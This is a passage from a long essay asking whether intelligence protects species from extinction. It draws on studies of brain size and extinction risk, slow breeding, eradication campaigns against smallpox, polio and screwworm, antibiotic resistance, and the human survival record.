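The difference shrinks so much because related species aren't independent pieces of evidence. They inherit similar brains, but they also inherit other traits and often live in the same places. If ten species of giant sloth all had small brains and all died out, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The family-tree correction accounts for this, but it may go too far. If small brains caused the sloths to die out as a group, then discounting what the group had in common also discounts part of the real effect. The true difference could be more than 14%, but the 83% figure is misleading on its own.

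Related species often share a region, for example. The sloths, armadillos and marsupials in the study included many very large species with small brains, and these groups lived mostly in South America and Australia, where extinctions were especially severe. The largest extinct member of the sloth and anteater group in the data weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest living one is an anteater of about 24 kg. Elephants and their relatives, which have large brains, had a proportionally much smaller drop in maximum size, from 11 tonnes to 3.9. Brain size may explain the difference, but it may also be that the animals of Australia and the Americas had no experience of human hunters.

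Dembitzer and colleagues also found that body mass mattered more than brain size. A model using only body mass and ancestry scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, and adding brain size raised this to 0.84. The improvement was statistically clear but small, and some of it may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The heaviest extinct species weighed nearly three times as much as the heaviest living one, so a straight line would tend to make the extinct species look small-brained because they were heavy. Refitting the data with a curve would show how much of the 14% remains.

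Brain size had been evolving at about the same rate in the survivors as in the victims. This suggests that the survivors' large brains evolved before the crisis for other reasons and happened to be useful during it.

### Large brains and slow breeding today

Among living mammals, species with larger brains relative to their body size seem to be more endangered, especially if they have small bodies. Abelson (2016), in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, compared relative brain size with status on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's ranking of species by extinction risk. He measured more than 1,650 museum specimens from 160 species in the Americas and also analysed a second set of over 600 species from around the world, according to the AFP news agency's *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016).

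Abelson suspects that part of the pattern in the Americas comes from what he calls "endangerment filtering". Many large North American mammals suffered heavy losses in the past. Today's list of endangered species leaves out those that died out and those that have since recovered under protection.

The correlation also does not explain why larger-brained species are in danger. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues investigated this using path analysis, in which researchers draw diagrams with arrows showing what might affect what. For example, brain size might affect the length of pregnancy, which might in turn affect extinction risk. Each diagram implies that certain traits should be unrelated once others are held fixed, and the researchers check whether this is true in the data. The team compared 36 diagrams using data on 474 mammal species, about a tenth of all living mammal species.

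The best-fitting model had no direct link from brain size to extinction risk. Species with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with higher risk, while litter size had no clear effect of its own. Large brains therefore seemed to raise extinction risk only indirectly, by slowing reproduction. Among the 94 primate species, however, larger brains were associated with higher risk even after the analysis accounted for slow breeding and population density.

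Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues criticise Abelson for ignoring traits such as weaning age. This is fair if the aim is to find out whether cleverness itself is harmful. But large brains lead to later weaning, so an analysis that holds weaning age fixed leaves out part of a large brain's effect on a species. Abelson's simpler comparison comes closer to measuring the total effect, although it is more easily confounded by other differences between species. In both analyses, larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction today.

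Path analysis can't prove the direction of causation, because the researchers choose it in advance. The sample also had too few rodents and bats, which make up most mammal species, and it left out species that were already extinct.

### How long recovery takes

The cost of slow breeding is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a disaster kills 90% of two populations. One can grow by 5% a year and the other by 50%. Each has to become ten times larger to return to its old size, so if *r* is the yearly growth rate, the number of years *t* is:

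*t* = ln 10 / ln(1 + *r*)

This gives about 47 years for the slow population and 6 for the fast one. Real populations grow more slowly as they fill their habitat, so both would probably take longer.

The slow population could make up for this by losing far fewer animals. To return to full size in the same six years or so, it could lose only about 24% of its members, whereas the fast population lost 90%.

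Slow breeders do even worse when losses are repeated:

| | Grows 5% a year | Grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover from a 90% loss | 47 years | 6 years |
| Size just after a third 90% loss, with 20 years between losses | 0.7% of original | 10% of original |
| Largest share it can lose every year without shrinking | 4.8% | 33% |

The last row is the most relevant to hunting. If hunters take 10% of each population every year, the fast-breeding population still grows, while the slow-breeding one halves in about 12 years. If the slow breeders were clever enough to avoid half of those deaths, they would lose only 5% a year to hunting, but their population would still shrink slightly.

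The evidence from hunted animals fits this. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* found that species with smaller litters were at greater risk, and suggests that their slow recovery adds to the danger from people.

### Fewer young, but safer ones

These calculations use a fixed growth rate, but a species that has few young can still do well if most of them survive. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, tested whether this happens in primates.

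If one primate species has a relative brain size one standard deviation above another's (a standard deviation is a typical amount by which species differ), its females on average first give birth 0.6 standard deviations later and have a yearly birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower. Its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer, which doesn't look like enough to make up for the slower reproduction. In the largest-brained primates, the population would grow very slowly even if no animal ever died.

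Song and van Schaik suspected that the missing benefit was better survival of the young. They collected long-term records for 18 species of wild primates, all from populations that people did not hunt or feed, in largely undisturbed habitat. Females in species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive to breeding age, even though they took longer to reach it. The benefit was already visible in the first year of life, and it was larger than the benefit of a larger body.

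They think parents are responsible, since larger-brained parents may be better at feeding their young, watching for predators and driving them off. They also consider that, because young primates often die if their mother does, any species whose mothers live long and breed slowly might keep more of its young alive, whatever its brain size. Eighteen species are too few to be confident about which explanation is right.

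The study also shows why the same trait might be an advantage in an undisturbed forest and a burden near people. Parents can protect an infant from a leopard, but when a hunter shoots the mother, the species loses a breeding adult and probably her infant too. A species that relies on keeping deaths rare has few ways to make up its losses when deaths become common.

### Birds that try new foods

Brain size is only an indirect measure of flexible behaviour, but in birds biologists can measure the behaviour itself. An international team of biologists searched 204 ornithology journals for reports of birds eating new foods or getting food in new ways, and in 2020 published an analysis of more than 3,800 cases. In one case, great cormorants in New Zealand timed their fishing to ferry movements at a wharf, where propeller currents confused the fish.

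In a comparison of 8,641 bird species, those with at least one recorded innovation had a lower risk of extinction and were more likely to have stable or growing populations. Among the 1,248 species with at least one innovation, those with more innovations had a lower risk, after adjustment for how much researchers had studied each species.

That adjustment matters because people see common birds more often, and common birds are rarely endangered. The biologists also controlled for region and for whether a species lives in cities, and their result held. Some of the bias could remain, since observers have fewer chances to see a rare bird do something unusual.

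Innovative birds were less vulnerable to habitat destruction, but no less vulnerable to invasive species or to overexploitation, which for birds mainly means hunting and trapping. This isn't surprising, since the database covers only feeding. A bird that will try new foods may find something else to eat when its forest disappears, but this doesn't protect it from hunters.

A larger brain may also limit reproduction less in birds than in mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues point out that in birds whose chicks hatch helpless, the mother often has help raising them, so a larger brain need not mean fewer offspring.

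### Whether brains help against hunters

Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that large brains may have helped Ice Age mammals survive human hunters, but their study recorded which species survived without separating deaths caused by hunting from those caused by climate change. Larger-brained mammals may have been better at avoiding people, or at remembering where to find water in a drought. The data fit either explanation, so they don't contradict the finding that innovative birds have no advantage against hunting.

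Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied hunting more directly by analysing 228 mammal species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with higher extinction risk. After controlling for these, larger brains were associated with lower risk, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). Larger brains could give some protection from hunters, with slow breeding cancelling out the benefit, but this study is weak evidence for that.

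There is better evidence that brains help individuals escape. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* describes a study of 486 small birds in Finland over two winters. Birds that pygmy owls caught had skulls 2–7% smaller than birds they didn't catch, but only when the risk from owls was high. Larger-brained birds might have been better at avoiding owls, or just better fed. They also seem to be better at escaping cars. In *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, the proportion of birds killed by traffic fell from 60% at the smallest relative brain sizes to zero at the largest.

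Sperm whales in the nineteenth-century North Pacific probably learned defensive tactics against whalers from one another. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell, in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, analysed American whalers' logbooks and found that the rate at which whalers harpooned the whales they sighted fell by about 58% within the first few years of whaling in a region. They ruled out the explanation that the earliest crews were simply more skilled. Selection is also an unlikely explanation, because sperm whales breed too slowly to have changed much in so short a time.

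This did not save most of them. According to *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, there were about two million sperm whales before whaling began in 1712 and about 850,000 now. Whalers targeted the whales deliberately and could also learn. They went on killing whales from open boats for decades, then returned in the twentieth century with engine-driven ships and far better weapons. Intense whaling also seems to have disrupted the whales' social groups, which held back recovery for another decade or two. The species survived, but its population had fallen by more than half by the time large-scale whaling ended.

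Learning from others can also keep animals from adapting. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* gives the example of killer whales off the west coast of North America that learn from their group to eat Chinook salmon. Their numbers have fallen as the salmon have become scarcer, although other prey is available. The cognitive buffer hypothesis assumes that an animal able to change its behaviour will do so, and these whales do not fit that assumption well.

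### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the different periods they cover. Abelson's later study of 224 carnivore species, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, looked at extinctions between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out, except among the heaviest tenth. But Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues examined 105 living carnivore species and found that larger brains indirectly raised extinction risk.

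Abelson argues that human pressure now overwhelms any advantage a large brain used to give. This is plausible, especially for slow breeders that people hunt, but the two carnivore studies also measure different things. The fossil study counts species that died out, while the Red List assesses which species are likely to, and some of those may recover. Studies of living mammals also leave out species that people have already wiped out. If Dembitzer and colleagues are right, many of those had small brains, so leaving them out could make large brains look like a greater disadvantage than they are.

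The choice of species matters too, partly because species face different threats. González-Suárez and Revilla (2014), in *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process*, found that large, widespread mammals tend to suffer from both hunting and habitat change, while small mammals with narrow ranges mostly suffer from habitat change alone. Results from a sample full of large mammals will therefore reflect the effects of hunting more. But differences in threats don't explain everything. In *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation*, marsupials at risk of extinction had larger brains than others among large-bodied species, but smaller brains among small-bodied species. Abelson, by contrast, had found that the link between large brains and extinction risk was strongest in small mammals.

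*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) adds some support for the view that large brains are now a disadvantage. It compared traits and threats in 314 species and found that greater brain mass was associated with higher risk from hunting, farming, building and climate change. The study deserves less weight than the global ones because it is hard to tell how well it separates brain size from body size. At one point Asanbe also interprets a negative effect of body mass as showing that larger species are in more danger, when it means the reverse.

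Brain size is not the main factor in which species survive under either hypothesis. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* found that the most reliable predictors of extinction risk on islands were how large an area a species occupies and how many kinds of habitat it uses.

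## Human campaigns to eradicate simple organisms

In a few cases, people have tried for decades to kill every member of a simple species. These campaigns are the best evidence on how simpler life copes with a targeted threat, since nothing hunts down the survivors of an asteroid impact, and whalers killed sperm whales for oil, not to make them extinct. People eradicated smallpox, but polio still circulates in two countries. The New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, was gone from North America for years and is now back in Texas.

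The smallpox and polio viruses belong in the comparison because they multiply, mutate and adapt by selection, although some biologists don't count viruses as alive.

### Smallpox had nowhere to hide

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, when there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

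The smallpox virus infected only people, so no wild animal could bring it back. Almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and they rarely infected others before they felt ill. A single dose of vaccine protected people for years, and it often worked even a few days after exposure.

Every smallpox patient had caught the virus from somebody and might pass it to somebody else, so health workers could use each case to find others and didn't have to vaccinate everybody. In Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so his team traced each patient's contacts and vaccinated only the people around them. The outbreak stopped, and other countries adopted the method.

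Simple life can also be dependent, although in the fragility argument dependence is a drawback of capability. The smallpox virus was about as simple as anything that evolves, yet it depended completely on humans, who learned how to stop it.

The smallpox virus still exists in freezers at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1978 a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died.

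### Polio is down to two countries

Polio has no animal reservoir either, and the vaccines against it work well. In the early 1990s Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). Worldwide, the number of children paralysed by polio has fallen by 99% since 1988, when the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) began. Two of the three types of wild virus are extinct. Type 2 was officially declared extinct in 2015 and type 3 in 2019, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026).

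Type 1 poliovirus was nearly eradicated too. WHO (2026) counts only six cases worldwide in 2021, but 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by late October, twice its total for 2025, and Pakistan confirmed its twelfth of the year on 4 December. The 2026 total is therefore at least 54, more than in all of 2025. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives a target of stopping wild polio transmission in 2026, which the campaign will almost certainly miss.

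The biggest biological difference between polio and smallpox is that most polio infections go unnoticed. Only about one in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, the virus may have infected hundreds of others. Testing sewage helps, and in 2025 WHO recorded 760 detections of wild virus in sewage and other samples, besides the 52 cases. But a positive sewage sample shows only which neighbourhood has the virus, not which children are infected. Vaccinators therefore can't just work outwards from each patient, and have to reach nearly every young child several times.

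This is hard to do without going to people's homes. The Taliban suspended house-to-house vaccination in autumn 2024 and now allow vaccination only at mosques and other fixed sites. Kamal Shah, a former UNICEF officer, says in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) that families cannot take their children to the mosques. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials instead blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Both explanations could be right, since returning families are among the people vaccinators are most likely to miss. The suspension probably doesn't explain all the cases, because they rose from six in 2023 to 25 in 2024, and it covered only the last few months of that year.

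Pakistan has done better, with cases falling from 74 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Militants there still attack vaccination teams, and Arab News reports that suspected militants killed two police officers guarding a team in November. Four of the 12 cases in 2026 were in Bannu, a district where security restrictions keep vaccinators away from some children. GPEI also had to plan for a 30% budget cut in 2026.

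The campaign's oral vaccine has also caused outbreaks. It contains live, weakened virus, which can spread from child to child where few are immune and can evolve to paralyse again. WHO counts 246 cases from vaccine-derived viruses in 2025, nearly five times the number from wild virus. Most were type 2, whose wild form no longer exists. In 2016 countries removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine to prevent such outbreaks, but vaccine-derived type 2 was still circulating in some places, and children born afterwards had little protection against it.

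### The screwworm came back

The screwworm seems harder to eradicate than polio because it can live on any warm-blooded animal, nobody checks wild deer for infestation, and there is no vaccine. But a female usually mates only once, and if she mates with a sterile male, her eggs don't hatch. The American entomologist Edward Knipling saw that people could exploit this by breeding huge numbers of flies in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from aircraft.

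Suppose an area has *N* wild males and as many females, and the population would multiply by *R* each generation if people left it alone. Aircraft release *S* sterile males each generation, which compete equally for mates. The share of females that mate with a fertile male is *N*/(*N* + *S*), so the number of wild males in the next generation is:

*N*(next) = *R* × *N* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

With *R* = 5, a million wild males and nine million sterile males released each generation, the number of wild males falls to 500,000 in the first generation, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and, in the fifth, less than one. Real campaigns take much longer because flies don't mix so evenly. Still, the method has the rare advantage of becoming more effective as the population shrinks. In most eradication campaigns the last survivors are the hardest to reach, but here the sterile males look for the wild females,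 so nobody needs to know where the females are.

The population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*R* − 1) × *N*, which in this example means more than four sterile males for every wild one. With only three million sterile males, the wild population would grow to 1.25 million in the next generation, and the same release would then fall even further short. An outbreak can therefore keep growing despite the releases if it outgrows the factories' capacity to produce sterile flies.

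The United States eradicated the screwworm fly in 1966, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026), but flies kept crossing from Mexico. So the campaign moved south through Mexico and Central America to Panama, where the land is narrow enough for regular releases of sterile flies to maintain a barrier. The fly reappeared among wild deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, and sterile flies eliminated it again within months.

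The barrier failed in 2023. Cases surged in Panama, and the fly spread through Central America and Mexico. KEDT, a public broadcaster in South Texas, reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement, illegal livestock trading, environmental pressures, and gaps in surveillance and response. Success had also reduced the capacity to respond. A large factory in southern Mexico had closed about a decade earlier, once Mexico was free of the fly.

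On 3 June 2026, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) confirmed a case of New World screwworm in a three-week-old calf in Texas. Detections fell sharply in August and September (KEDT, *New World screwworm cases surge to 79*, 2026), but rose to 36 in October and 104 in November. By 29 November there had been 191 infestations across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 97 of them still active. Only two were in elk and nearly all the others were in livestock and pets, perhaps just because people check their own animals more carefully than wild ones.

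Officials are releasing sterile flies again and restricting the movement of livestock. The USDA is also reopening the border to Mexican cattle in stages, with inspections and other safeguards (USDA, 2026). People want to get rid of the fly but also to trade cattle, and moving cattle can spread it.

| | Smallpox | Polio | Screwworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal reservoir | None | None | Any warm-blooded animal |
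| Visible symptoms | Nearly always | Paralysis in about 1 infection in 200 | Clear in livestock, mostly unseen in wildlife |
| Main tool | One dose of vaccine | Several doses of vaccine | Sterile flies |
| Sustained effort | Until the last case | Since 1988, with bans, attacks and budget cuts | For decades, until the barrier failed |
| Position in late 2026 | Eradicated | Endemic in two countries | Spreading in three US states |

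Animal hosts alone did not determine whether people could eradicate an organism. People cleared the screwworm from a whole continent even though it had many animal hosts, while polio has none and persists. In both cases, people left some of the organisms alive and then reduced or lost control of the measures holding them back.

### Every refuge, or just one

To eradicate an organism, people have to clear every refuge, because it can survive in any one they miss. With 1,000 independent refuges, a campaign would need about a 99.93% chance of clearing each one to have even odds of clearing them all.

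Repeating a campaign helps a great deal if each round misses different places. If each round of vaccination misses a random 5% of children, only about six in a million have had no dose after four rounds. But if the same 5% live where vaccinators can't go, four rounds still miss all of them. This is common-cause failure in reverse, because one barrier protects many of the virus's refuges at once. In Bannu and southern Afghanistan, people create that barrier by keeping vaccinators out, so polio persists partly because of conflict among the capable agents it infects.

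A single survivor can't always restore a population. A virus in an isolated village can run out of people to infect, and one wild fly among thousands of sterile males will probably leave no young. But a population that can sustain itself in a refuge can spread back into places that people have cleared. Malawi and Mozambique had nine cases of wild polio between them in 2021 and 2022, from a virus that had come from Pakistan. The screwworm spread from Panama to Texas in about three years. People cleaning up computer worms face the same problem, and so would anyone taking emergency measures against a rogue AI.

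### How ten resistant cells become ten billion

WHO also tried to eradicate malaria from 1955 to 1969 but gave up. One reason was that many mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, the main insecticide, and many malaria parasites became resistant to chloroquine, the main drug.

The number of resistant cells to expect in an infection is the population size multiplied by the frequency of resistance. If a patient carries 10¹⁰ bacteria, and one in 10⁹ happens to resist a drug, then:

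10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10 resistant cells

The resistant cells exist before the patient takes the first pill. A mutant passes its resistance on when it divides, so some patients have many more resistant cells than the average of ten, and others have none. If each cell became resistant independently, the chance of having none would be only about 1 in 22,000. The drug kills nearly all the other cells, and unless the immune system kills the resistant ones, they are left with all the food and space.

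In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues filmed bacteria evolving in this way. They built a 120 by 60 cm dish with bands of the antibiotic trimethoprim, whose concentration rose about tenfold from band to band towards the middle. They put ordinary *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in the drug-free bands at the ends. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters*, a review of resistance testing, describes how the bacteria used up the food where they started, and then resistant mutants swam into the next band, where food was plentiful. Their descendants stopped at the following border until a further mutation let some cross. In less than two weeks, bacteria were growing in the middle, at more than 1,000 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors.

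The bacteria needed the intermediate bands, because none got across when Baym and colleagues put a very high drug concentration right next to the drug-free zone. Selection can produce high resistance through many small steps, but each step requires a mutation that some cell already has or soon acquires.

The result also held for ampicillin. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* reached the band with the highest concentration within nine days, and samples from the dish tolerated more than 400 times as much of the drug as the original strain did.

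Bacteria can also survive a drug without being resistant to it, by lying dormant until the drug is gone. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes experiments in which *E. coli* went through repeated cycles of heavy treatment and regrowth. These cycles selected for strains in which 1,000 to 10,000 times as many cells survived the drug through dormancy.

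#### Two drugs at once

Now suppose a doctor gives two drugs together, and resistance to each requires a separate mutation with a frequency of 10⁻⁹. The frequency of cells with both is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸, so the expected number in the patient is:

10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁻⁸

On average, about one in a hundred million such patients would have a doubly resistant cell. But the same two drugs can fail if the doctor gives the first one alone before adding the second. The first drug's ten survivors may grow back to 10¹⁰ cells, and about ten of those will resist the second drug too. Treating with the first drug alone thus plays the same role as the intermediate band in Baym's dish.

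The calculation assumes that no single change defeats both drugs, which isn't always true. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* compared bacteria that had evolved resistance to three antibiotics from different classes and found 22 shared resistance genes. Some of these control pumps that push drugs out of the cell. If one cell in 10¹² has a mutation that protects it from both drugs, the expected number of cells resistant to both rises to 0.01, a million times the earlier figure. Bacteria can also pick up several resistance genes at once from other bacteria.

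The smallpox vaccine was hard to evade for the same reason that drug combinations are. It trained the immune system to attack many parts of the virus at once, so a mutation that disguised one part gave the virus little protection.

### Where selection beats foresight, and where it loses

The bacteria in Baym's dish evolved resistance to trimethoprim without having to identify it, whereas people have to notice a danger and understand it well enough to respond. When the polio campaign's planners removed type 2 from the vaccine, they understood the danger but misjudged how much of the virus was left. Selection also needs no funding or political agreement, both of which the campaign has struggled to keep.

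Selection depends on large populations, which most simple organisms have and most clever animals lack. If one person in 10⁹ could survive some new plague, about eight people would be left, scattered across the world and quite possibly unable to find one another. Ten bacteria that double every 20 minutes can become ten billion in about ten hours, given enough food. Simplicity alone isn't enough, however, because screwworms are simple too, but a few hundred of them surrounded by sterile males have little genetic variation and only a few generations left.

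Doctors can anticipate resistance and prescribe two drugs from the first day to prevent it, while selection cannot prepare bacteria for a combination they have never met. Doctors learned this from failed treatment in the 1940s, when many tuberculosis patients improved on streptomycin alone and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. Trials soon showed that adding a second drug made this much rarer. Doctors elsewhere could read those results and change their treatment without losing as many patients themselves. Bacteria benefit from resistance that evolved in another patient only if they descend from those resistant bacteria or pick up their genes.

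## Homo sapiens and the human species that died out

*Homo sapiens* has survived every natural disaster of the past 300,000 years or so, and its history is the longest test of whether learning from one another protects a species. Several other human species also made tools and lived in groups, but all of them died out, which makes them a rough control group.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

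Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to set a limit on the natural risk. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is always μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is:

P(survive) = *e*^(−μ*t*)

They cautiously set *t* at 200,000 years, roughly the age of some well-dated modern human fossils from Ethiopia.

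| Yearly risk | μ*t* | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 14.3 | Less than one in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 2.3 | About one in ten |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | About 82% |

They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The second limit is much less secure. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, people would have survived this long about one time in ten. This doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true risk is lower, because that chance also depends on how plausible each level of risk seemed beforehand.

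The last row of the table shows roughly the risk a typical mammal species faces. Humans could face 11 times that risk and still meet the stricter limit.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a figure of 1 in 870,000, which comes from the same calculation with *t* set at the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. It reflects the survival of a lineage in which most species died out. All of these limits leave out nuclear war and other dangers that early humans never faced.

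### Only survivors can do the sum

Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can do this calculation, however dangerous its world was. A long record of survival might therefore reflect luck.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would usually have a short record. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while science takes a million years on average but can arise by chance at any time. Most species die out first. The few that do develop science must have done so unusually early, after an average of:

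1 / (1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 999 years

They would look back on about 1,000 years of history instead of 200,000. In this model, survivorship bias can weaken the limits only slightly, one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and the other from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The reply fails if science can't arise early. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that develops it has a 200,000-year record, so the record is no evidence about the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 500 million (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). If science had a better chance than that of arising early, most species that develop it would have short records. They add that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more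 than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe.

However, people made art long before they could date fossils. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, after hundreds of thousands of years without it. This suggests that something, perhaps the climate, held people back everywhere. An early start to science may have been very unlikely, but it is hard to believe that the odds were as low as one in hundreds of millions, so the reply mostly succeeds.

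The limits also fit what geologists know about natural disasters. Asteroids more than 5 km across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Volcanoes are the exception, since one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 18 of them, so they can't usually wipe out the species.

### Toba

The eruption of Mount Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that people have ever witnessed. Some researchers have argued that it caused a volcanic winter and nearly wiped out *Homo sapiens*. Archaeologists can test this because Toba's ash has a recognisable chemistry. They look for microscopic shards of it at ancient campsites, then compare what people left behind before and after the ash fell.

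People at Shinfa-Metema 1, a site in north-west Ethiopia, hunted land animals and caught fish in waterholes that shrank during the dry season. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa*, the eruption seems to have made the dry season longer, and people came to rely even more on fish, which are easy to catch in a shrinking pool. This took flexibility but no foresight or new invention, because they already fished every dry season.

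Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) found ash from the eruption in a rock shelter at Pinnacle Point, South Africa, about 9,000 km from the volcano, as they report in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*. People used the shelter throughout the eruption and more intensively afterwards. They may have been thriving, or the shelter could also have filled up because conditions were worse elsewhere. Smith and colleagues ask whether the coast was a refuge, perhaps the only one.

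Eastern Africa probably had no volcanic winter after the Toba eruption. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. In many years, a dark layer and a light layer settle on the lake bed. The light layer consists of algae that bloom when cool, windy weather stirs up nutrients. It was much thicker in the first dry season after the eruption than in the years before, but no thicker than many layers from the following decades. The researchers conclude that the drought after the eruption lasted less than two years and that the region cooled by about 0.5 °C at most.

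People in eastern Africa may have survived the Toba eruption mainly because it did them little harm. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that most other great ape populations did not crash at the time either, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Because apes without fire or stone-tipped weapons also survived, Toba is weak evidence that human capability protected people.

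India was a harder test, because thick ash fell on parts of it. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kinds of stone tools at Dhaba in layers from about 80,000 to 65,000 years ago. The researchers think *Homo sapiens* made them, but they infer this from the tools, since India has no human fossils from the period. The dates just before and just after the eruption are also about 7,000 years apart, which is long enough for one group to die out and another with similar tools to replace it.

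People may have disappeared from south-east Arabia. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record there between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different tools before and after it, and suggests the Toba eruption as a possible cause. But the gap lasted about 20,000 years, so it could have had other causes.

A later eruption near Naples about 40,000 years ago shows more clearly how distance can protect people. *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption* reports a marked break in occupation at sites in southern Italy close to the volcano, while people at some sites in the Balkans seem to have carried on as before.

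### A crash that may never have happened

Human ancestors may have come much closer to extinction long before Toba. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu and colleagues claimed that the population ancestral to everyone alive today fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed small for about 117,000 years.

They inferred this from the genomes of 3,154 living people. Any two copies of a gene descend from a single copy in some past ancestor, and that ancestor tends to be more recent in a small population. With *N* breeding individuals, the chance that two copies come from the same copy in the previous generation is 1/(2*N*), or 1 in 2,560 if *N* is 1,280. The supposed crash lasted about 4,700 generations, assuming 25 years for each. Of the pairs of copies with no common ancestor more recent than the crash, about 84% would have one during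 it, compared with about 21% if the population had been 10,000. A real crash should therefore leave a large cluster of common ancestors from that time.

Other geneticists doubt that the human population crashed about 900,000 years ago. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, point out that the signal appears only in African populations, even though Africans and non-Africans had largely the same ancestors at that time. The later migration out of Africa could have hidden an older signal in non-Africans, but Deng and colleagues think the signal is probably a statistical artefact. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than a similar model without it.

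The fossils don't support the claim either. Chris Stringer, a specialist in human evolution, says in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that severe global climate change should have left more of a gap in the fossil record everywhere. But human fossils of about this age come from several parts of the world.

*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* proposes a different history, in which people today descend from two populations that separated and later merged. In this history, one population went through a sharp bottleneck after the split, but this may only mean that a small group moved away and founded a new population, while the rest of the species could have been doing well.

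The crash is too doubtful to support either argument. If it happened, it would show that human ancestors could come close to extinction, but also that a tiny population could survive for more than 100,000 years.

### The species that died out

There is no doubt that the other human species are gone, although how long each one lasted depends on where researchers draw its boundaries.

| Species | How long it lasted |
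|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | Over 1.7 million years |
| *Homo habilis* | About 700,000 years |
| Neanderthals | About 210,000 to 400,000 years |
| *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 years so far |

*Homo erectus* had a smaller brain than Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens*, but it existed for longer than Neanderthals did or *Homo sapiens* has so far. Hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, had a median species lifespan of about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If their extinction risk was constant, that is about 0.7 extinctions per species per million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for primates in general.

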